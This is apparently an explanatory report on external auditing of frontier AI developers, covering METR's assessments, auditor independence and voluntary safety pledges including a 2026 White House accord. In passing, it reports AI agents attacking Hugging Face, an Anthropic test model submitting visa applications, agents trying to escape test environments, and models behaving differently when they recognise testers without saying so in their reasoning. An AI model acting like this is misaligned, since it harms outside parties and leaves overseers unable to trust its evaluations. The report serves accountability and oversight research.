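The Hugging Face investigation exceeded AAL-1 in some respects. METR had more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, drew its main conclusions from this direct evidence and tested whether the data were complete. In other respects the investigation barely reached AAL-1. The team spent six days on site, less than the few weeks typical of that level, and had no access to the main model. It relied on OpenAI's statements for several important facts, including that the prototype was never meant for release and that nobody had redacted the transcripts. Above all, METR did not examine how OpenAI makes decisions or protects its systems, which an AAL-2 auditor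 would have to do. AAL-1 is a fair grade for METR's conclusions about the agents, but not for OpenAI's safety practices as a whole, which METR didn't assess.

The Anthropic assessment came closer to AAL-2. METR had what it calls high access, and Anthropic gave the embedded team access much like an employee's, which should make it easier to compare what the company says with what its staff do. But AAL-2 requires months, and METR published only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. The assessment also covered only how much AI accelerates research, rather than security, release decisions and safeguards across the company.

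The heavy redactions do not lower the grade, because an assurance level describes how sure the auditor can be, not how much the public can verify. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to publish shortened or redacted reports while boards and sometimes regulators see the full version. A reader of the November assessment therefore has to judge separately how much METR was able to learn and how far to trust METR where the published report omits its evidence.

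METR's continuing work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 without any new technology. The team would need to stay for many months, repeat a sample of Anthropic's safety tests, and compare the records of several release decisions with the company's policy. It would also have to state publicly which parts of the company it had examined.

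## How to tell whether an assessor is independent and the result reliable

An assessor can spend months inside a company and still reach a wrong conclusion, or be unable to show that its conclusion is right. Readers can rarely repeat the work, so they have to look at the conditions the assessor worked under. Payment, personal ties, restrictions on publishing and the model's behaviour during testing can distort a result.

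### Who pays

Most auditors are paid by the companies they examine. Certifiers such as Schellman and BSI charge the firms they certify, and accountants charge the companies whose accounts they audit. A client that dislikes its auditor's opinion can look for another.

Financial auditing shows what can happen when an assessor depends on fees from the company it assesses. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created a public body to inspect auditors. Those rules did not extend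 to Germany, where EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist in 2020. EY's evidence was also weak, because for part of that time it had relied on papers from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly.

Experimental evidence also suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked. The ordinary auditors tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment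 changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone.

No frontier developer has its evaluators assigned in this way, but METR at least takes no fee from developers. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. UK AISI is one of its donors, so when both organisations test the same model, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected assessors.

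METR accepts free use of the developers' models, and Gyges argues that this is payment in another form, since model use is the main thing these companies sell. The objection has some force. Free access for testing a model only makes the test possible, but METR also uses the models in its own research and engineering, and would otherwise have to pay for that use. A developer could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing access, even when no assessment was under way. METR states the value of the access, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, which lets readers judge the size of the benefit.

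Some of METR's donations are linked to investors in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 in 2025, including matching funds, from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR's published rule on donations mentions employees of AI companies but not investors. Gyges also traces $10 million that METR received from a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but admits to having no proof. These links seem a weaker threat to independence than a fee, because the donors don't commission the assessments, but readers should still know about them.

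The other assessors have different interests:

- Apollo Research started on philanthropic grants. A reader who relies on its results in OpenAI's system cards should ask whether OpenAI paid for the tests.
- AVERI's backers, among them the insurer AIUC, have an interest in what its auditing standards demand.
- Accenture is a commercial firm with a business relationship to the company it evaluates. In December 2025 it and Anthropic formed a joint group to help large companies adopt Claude.

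Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to pass that test easily, but it sells work that is worth more if Claude has a good reputation. The ISO/IEC glossary treats this kind of user interest as second-party. Commercial auditing of this sort is growing, and The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) points out that the developers being assessed pay for it.

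### Personal ties

An assessor that refuses a company's money can still have friends on its staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

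An assessor with friends at a developer might soften a finding, while one who entered the field out of fear of AI might exaggerate it. Neither background shows which way a given report leans, so it helps to check whether the assessor has published some conclusions that would disappoint their friends and some that would disappoint their critics.

The most specific complaint concerns the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, soon after METR published its analysis. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the work would have been allowed even under the American rules for financial auditors, which disqualify an auditor whose spouse sits on the client's board during the audit. But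 OpenAI and Christiano could still have been discussing the post before the investigation ended. No public evidence suggests that the marriage affected the findings, several of which were embarrassing for OpenAI.

Gyges argues that, by the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to decline to assess Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving and whom METR thanked in some early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

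AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. Curi gives the example of an Anthropic employee who recently left for METR. Such a recruit knows where the company's problems are likely to be, but may also have friends there. Scarcity is a convincing reason not to disqualify every assessor with a connection, but a poor reason to let the connected person work on the assessment alone or to leave the connection out of the report.

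METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Readers should look for that disclosure in each report, because they can't count on finding the facts elsewhere. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality, which cover subjects including funding and relationships with laboratories. Only information at the lowest level is public.

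### Desks inside the company

Under Dario Amodei's plan, evaluators work beside the staff they assess. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked two people about this arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that auditors come to see things as the company does.

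The record of bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, partly supports Edwards. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned an internal review of its supervision, which found its staff too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors had legal authority, while Gyges expects METR's staff to understand that they will lose their place if they don't "play nice".

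Chiodo still wants auditors to have access to the company. He told Krywko that they need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He objects to the socializing that comes with this access, which a company could limit by rotating the evaluators and having colleagues who never worked on site check their conclusions.

The case for giving assessors inside access is that they would otherwise miss what a developer leaves out of its public reports. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In the August 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of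 two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one, and only an assessor who had seen both could tell readers so.

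In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical in May, before its staff began working inside Anthropic. It wrote then that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). METR later updated that review and published both versions with an account of the differences. Anthropic gave METR more access after the criticism, possibly in response to it.

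This is decent evidence that Anthropic had not captured METR by November. But the staff who did the November work had been at the company for only eleven weeks, and deference could take longer to develop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they started on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic employs thousands, so a team of that size can answer a narrow question well but could easily overlook problems elsewhere in the company.

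Gyges accuses METR of letting people mistake it for a regulator. METR had disclaimed that role in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which says it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The more serious point is the lack of legal authority, and Amodei now appears to accept part of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

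### What the company may delete

Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but promised the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a developer that reserves such rights in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to decide what is published.

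The promise protects conclusions better than it protects evidence. If a company can delete the data behind an awkward finding on commercial grounds, it has little need to delete the finding itself, because readers are left with an opinion and no evidence for it. Something similar happened when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. That doesn't imply bad faith, since Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions, even though they are unflattering for a company whose chief executive wants AI to slow down.

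Enough survived for readers to see how uncertain the main estimate is. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, METR found scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Publishing this range makes an assessor much easier to trust than publishing only "twice as fast" would, because readers can see how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

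On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, repeating the company's worry about helping other developers, but accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a reason for not publishing something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026).

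Byrne's argument is stronger. If the committee keeps the report confidential, Anthropic's rivals learn nothing from it. The report could still leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting only a few members or a technical adviser read it on Anthropic's premises. A second reader without ties to METR or Anthropic would also address the complaint that everything now depends on METR's word.

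Redactions are not always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2025) saw drafts with and without redactions and commented on what the company chose to redact. A developer can allow both practices without revealing secrets, so their absence from a report is a bad sign.

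### Models that respond to who is asking

Even an assessor who has no ties to the developer and is free to publish anything could get a misleading result if the model behaves differently for assessors than for everyone else. Modern models often have the information they would need to do this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text the model reads, and models may also find names in files and settings.

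Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, measured the effect for the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in August 2026. They created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The model saw an email address and a short memory file with the user's name and background. It then got the same questions for every identity, about 100 for each set-up. It had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. None of the tasks concerned the user's identity.

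On average, the differences were small. With famous AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, and it refused borderline requests no less often. Individual names could have much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. With the linguist Emily Bender, it treated them as suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment and consider the effect almost certainly an accident of training.

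The invented employees are more worrying for auditors than the famous figures, because a tester can have a recognisable employer without being famous. Claude's answers shifted in the same direction for both groups, but less for the invented employees. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest shift of all 280 came from a made-up person with an address at Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The same person ranked only 37th on Claude, so testers can't assume that an identity neutral for one model is neutral for another.

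Zhong and colleagues also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning text. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in less than 2%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Outside testers rely heavily on reasoning text to learn whether a model suspects a test, but these results suggest they can no longer conclude much from reasoning text that doesn't mention suspicion.

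The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded others, not how well they did critical work, so it doesn't show that models cheat on safety tests. A shift of one or two points would not have changed SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of dangerous requests with its classifiers off. In small trials before the main study, tasks with clear-cut answers tended to show no effect, so scores on such tasks are probably more reliable than judgments about a model's character.

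Chiodo would sample what a model does when it doesn't "think that you're looking", in practice by reading records of ordinary use. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko that reading such records doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. The two methods can complement each other. An assessor can also run the same test twice, once from its own account and once from an account that looks like an ordinary customer's, and publish any difference.

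### What an assessor should disclose

A reader who is asked to rely on an outside assessment should expect it to state:

1. What the developer paid or gave the assessor, including the value of free model use, and any other business between them.
2. Which members of the team recently worked for the developer, own a stake in it or have a partner or close relative there, and what the assessor did about it.
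3. Who chose the assessor and the questions, and who could end the work early.
4. How many people did the work and for how long, and whether anyone from outside the on-site team checked the conclusions.
5. What the developer was entitled to delete, whether it deleted anything, which conclusions depend on the missing evidence, and who else has read the full version.
6. How far the main result moves under other reasonable methods.
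7. What the model could have learned about the tester from the account, email address or files, and whether the result was the same for an ordinary user.

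## How to check voluntary pledges to use outside auditors

Developers also announce outside checks that nobody has carried out yet, usually in joint pledges to governments. Six companies promised in the latest pledge, the White House accord of September 2026, to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Until they do, readers can judge only the wording of the pledge.

### What makes a pledge checkable

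Suppose a restaurant that has made customers ill promises "to work with independent hygiene experts". Nobody could ever show that it had broken that promise. If the owner instead promises that an inspector will visit by 1 March and that the score will be posted on the door, anyone can check the door on 2 March. The second promise has a date and a deliverable, meaning something an outsider can see. Such a promise is even stronger if the city sends the inspector and can close the kitchen.

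The value of a developer's pledge depends on its exact wording, its date, the deliverable, who checks it, and the penalty for failing. The wording comes first because press releases and headlines are often firmer than the pledge itself, and "will", "aim to" and "consider" are very different commitments. A company may keep a promise that has no checker or penalty, but outsiders may not be able to tell. A large customer can add a penalty by writing the promise into its contract with the developer.

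### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to "internal and external red-teaming" of their models for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, and to drawing on "independent domain experts" for every major public release within scope. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen signatories.

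The words "within scope" limited which models the pledge covered. The July text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release a capable model without having promised any outside test. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) instead applied the pledge to any model more powerful than the company's own best. This covered new best models from companies behind the frontier, but still left out cheaper or smaller models that were no more powerful than the company's flagship.

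The pledge set no minimum amount of outside testing, so a company could claim to have met it with a few days' work by a few experts. The one visible deliverable was the public reports the companies promised, which were to include the results of adversarial testing. The pledge assigned nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking it. The commitments were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but it is unclear whether a state or foreign law would end them.

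### How well the companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the eight commitments. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

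In the study, OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Two parts of the study concern outsiders. One is an indicator of whether a company had organised external red-teaming. The other is a separate commitment called "third-party reporting", which concerns bug bounties, although its name sounds like auditing. Its two indicators were whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in its models, and whether it had added AI to a bounty programme it already ran.

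| Companies | Evidence of external red-teaming | Score for third-party reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| Microsoft | No | 100% |
| Google, Meta | Yes | 50% |
| Adobe, Amazon, Inflection | No | 50% |
| Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | 0% |
| Apple, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce | No | 0% |

Only half of the companies showed that they had kept their pledge to use external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their internal and external red-teaming together covered all the risks in the pledge. Companies averaged 34% on third-party reporting, the second-lowest score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since people need to know about a bounty program before they can submit reports to it.

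A zero in the table means the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so the company may still have done the work privately. Adobe, for example, engaged outside security researchers, but Wang and colleagues did not count this as an organised red-teaming effort. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as proof that it had kept its pledge, but did not say the bounty covered its AI systems, so it got no point. A "yes" is also weak evidence, because it shows that a company brought in outsiders but not how long they worked or what they found.

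The two scorers used the same documents but disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 items. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the vague wording of the commitments. An ordinary reader would probably struggle to tell whether a company kept its promise.

The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the rest, but large AI companies may have tested their models even without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that, about six months after making a pledge, companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment. They praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, but don't treat it as proof that Anthropic met them.

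### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI but not Nvidia, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The wording on outside testing is weaker than in the 2023 pledge. The companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or governments. They also agreed to explain publicly how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no outsider takes part.

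In the same document, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check on that date whether it had done so. The promises about outside testing had no deadline, no one was appointed to check them and no penalty applied, so when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, the only consequence under the commitments was criticism.

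### The White House accord of September 2026

The current pledge came after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a public argument about whether to slow AI development. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met technology executives at the White House, and they signed a one-page document, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to put four layers of controls in place:

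1. Internal controls. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. The company gives a team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside check. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
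4. Board oversight. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The third layer is firmer than anything in the Seoul text because it lacks the qualifier "as appropriate". But it calls for an assessment of the company's controls, not its models, and the auditor checks only whether those controls work as the company intended. Suppose a developer intends its monitoring to catch half of all attempts by agents to break out of a test environment, and it does. An auditor could report that the control operates as intended, though most people would also want to know about the attempts it missed. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, because the company chooses the level of risk it will accept.

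The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both a commercial certifier that reads procedures and a nonprofit that tests models. The companies promised in 2023 to publish test results, but under the accord the auditor reports to a board committee.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If that is right, OpenAI had staff who saw the danger but lacked the authority to make executives act. An outside auditor could usefully ask how often the internal team has managed to delay something, and who overruled it when it failed.

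### Who signed

Six companies signed, represented by Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI). Trump also signed.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. They may still undergo outside testing, and Microsoft has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May. But when a customer uses an OpenAI model through a Microsoft product, OpenAI's pledge may not cover what Microsoft has built around the model. No foreign developer signed either, so the accord doesn't cover the Chinese models that many companies download and run themselves.

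Musk signed as the head of xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX when the signatories met again in December. The board committee will therefore presumably be made up of SpaceX directors, who also oversee rockets and satellites. Readers can check later whether any of its members know much about AI.

Unlike the other companies, Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. It also trains models, but the accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier" models, and Nvidia could argue that its models don't qualify. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for this kind of mismatch and recommended tailoring pledges to each company or to its place in the supply chain.

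### How binding the accord is

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as "deliberately light-touch", though Trump compared it to a constitution. Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text does raise the possibility of later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

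Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody come in and get into the models because they are so complex, yet the agreement's third step calls for just that. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, which is a different problem from a developer skipping its audit.

The executives mostly presented the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg described "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight, from internal reviews to outside auditors and the board, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Amodei also called it a start, and said the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

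Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Londono (2026) considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He wrote the article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation.

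Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to placing "so much faith in self-policing" and cited the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. He has a point about incentives, because a developer that spends three months on an audit while its rivals keep releasing models loses customers, and the accord does nothing to offset that loss. But Congress was at an impasse, and a pledge that companies can sign quickly may be better than waiting for a law, provided that someone checks whether they keep it.

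How much the accord adds also depends on the company. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already do, or had promised to do, some of what it contains. Anthropic already had METR staff in its offices when it signed, but the third layer would apparently be new for xAI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to follow up the accord. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to lead it. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

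*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system that developers would use to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

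The accord now has somebody who follows it up, which neither the 2023 nor the Seoul commitments had. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders responded by telling companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not attach a penalty to the warning. Stan notes that their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

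The government may still have some leverage. It could restrict releases, as it did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent auditor it didn't have would run a legal risk. Neither is a penalty for breaking the accord, and the task force has not publicly threatened to use either as one.

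According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a standards body.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House then published the following deadlines, which Stan lists:

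| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

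The dates are an improvement because they make the pledges easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company that cannot name one will have missed the deadline. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still called it nonbinding.

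The wording varies by deadline. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having minimum standards by the end of January but "will aim to" have the board committee meet. A company whose committee first meets in March will therefore have missed a target rather than broken a promise. Companies have a duty to announce only the roadmap, so one could hire its auditor on time and tell no one but the White House.

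The two documents also describe the auditor's job differently. In September the companies promised "independent assessments" of whether their controls work. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and the word "independent" describes only the board committee. The December statement is a summary and probably isn't meant to change the accord. But a company could quote whichever version gave it the easier task, so a reader should check which job the auditor's contract describes.

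The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the controls need not exist until a month later, so an auditor who starts on 2 January may have no standards to audit against for several weeks. The board committees are meant to review compliance by the end of January, which gives an auditor hired at the deadline one month at most. Even an AAL-1 audit, the lowest grade in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, takes a few weeks. The first board reviews will therefore probably depend on reports from the companies' own staff.

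### What the accord leaves undefined

The largest gap is who counts as an auditor, since no licence or accreditation exists for auditors of frontier AI. The accord does not define "independent", so the word may or may not exclude a firm that sells the developer other services. The choice of verb also matters, because METR takes no payment from AI companies. A developer can "partner with" METR, in the accord's words, but can hardly "hire" it in the ordinary sense. If the companies read the December wording literally, it favours commercial firms that charge fees.

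There is also no common standard to audit against. Each company sets its own minimum internal standards, due in January, so the six companies' standards may all differ. A developer with strict standards could fail its audit while a careless rival passes. The word "internal" also suggests that the standards may never be published, in which case the public would not know what a company had to do to pass.

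The deadlines don't determine what the auditor may see. An auditor who could only read policies and interview managers would probably have missed the agents' message boards at OpenAI. Whether an audit covers models that only staff use will matter at least as much, because one of those models did most of the damage at OpenAI.

The accord also leaves open whether anything will be published. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, which is normal for sensitive material. But a company's outside accountants also publish an opinion that shareholders can read, and the accord doesn't promise even a paragraph with the auditor's name and conclusion.

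Finally, Stan points out that the audits have no completion date. A company promises only to hire an auditor, so it can keep the promise by signing a contract, even if the audit is never finished.

Two developers could make very different audit arrangements on 31 December and both meet the deadline. One could sign with a certifier that will review the written procedures for a single product some time in 2028 and send a confidential letter to the board. The other could give a team of specialists a year of access to all its models, including unreleased ones, and let them publish their conclusions. Once the work is done, both developers could put "externally audited under the White House accord" in a press release.

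### Auditors named so far

The Reuters report of the December meeting, which The Jerusalem Post carried, names no auditor for any of the six companies. Some may have chosen one already without announcing it, and with more than three weeks to go none of them was late on 6 December. What is known about their existing arrangements gives some idea of where each starts from:

- Anthropic is the furthest along. METR, SecureBio and Accenture already work with it as outside evaluators, and it could probably present one of them as its "auditor or evaluator" without any new contract. A reader should then ask whether that evaluator checks Anthropic's controls, since METR's November assessment was about how fast AI is accelerating research.
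- OpenAI has let METR investigate one incident and plans to use outside auditors for complex incidents in future. Neither amounts to a regular check of its controls, so it would need a broader agreement.
- Google and Meta both took part in METR's pilot study of AI agents inside developers early in 2026. That was a study of one kind of risk over two months, and neither company has publicly presented it as a continuing audit.
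- SpaceX has the most to do as far as the public record shows. xAI has mentioned outside testers of Grok without naming them, and a named auditor with access to the company would be a clear change.
- Nvidia also starts from little public evidence. Wang and colleagues did credit it with external red-teaming in 2024.

A company doesn't violate the accord by relabeling an existing arrangement, because the accord doesn't require a new one. But in that case, the announcement isn't evidence that the accord changed anything.

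In January the most useful thing a company can publish is its auditor's name, because readers can then ask the auditor what it has agreed to examine, when it expects to finish and whether it may publish its findings. Naming the auditor reveals no trade secrets and nothing that would help an attacker. If a developer claims to have met the deadline but won't name its auditor, a buyer has no good reason to believe it has one.

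## The industry standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

The six companies that signed the White House accord must hire auditors before anyone has settled who is qualified to audit a frontier developer or what standard the auditors should apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could settle both questions. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is private, but it gets most of its authority from federal law.

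### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered representatives, and its members' fees fund it, according to 张's article *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to be a member.

FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its examiners can demand records and question staff. If they find violations, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers false or misleading information, and ordered it to pay them about $12.6 million plus interest.

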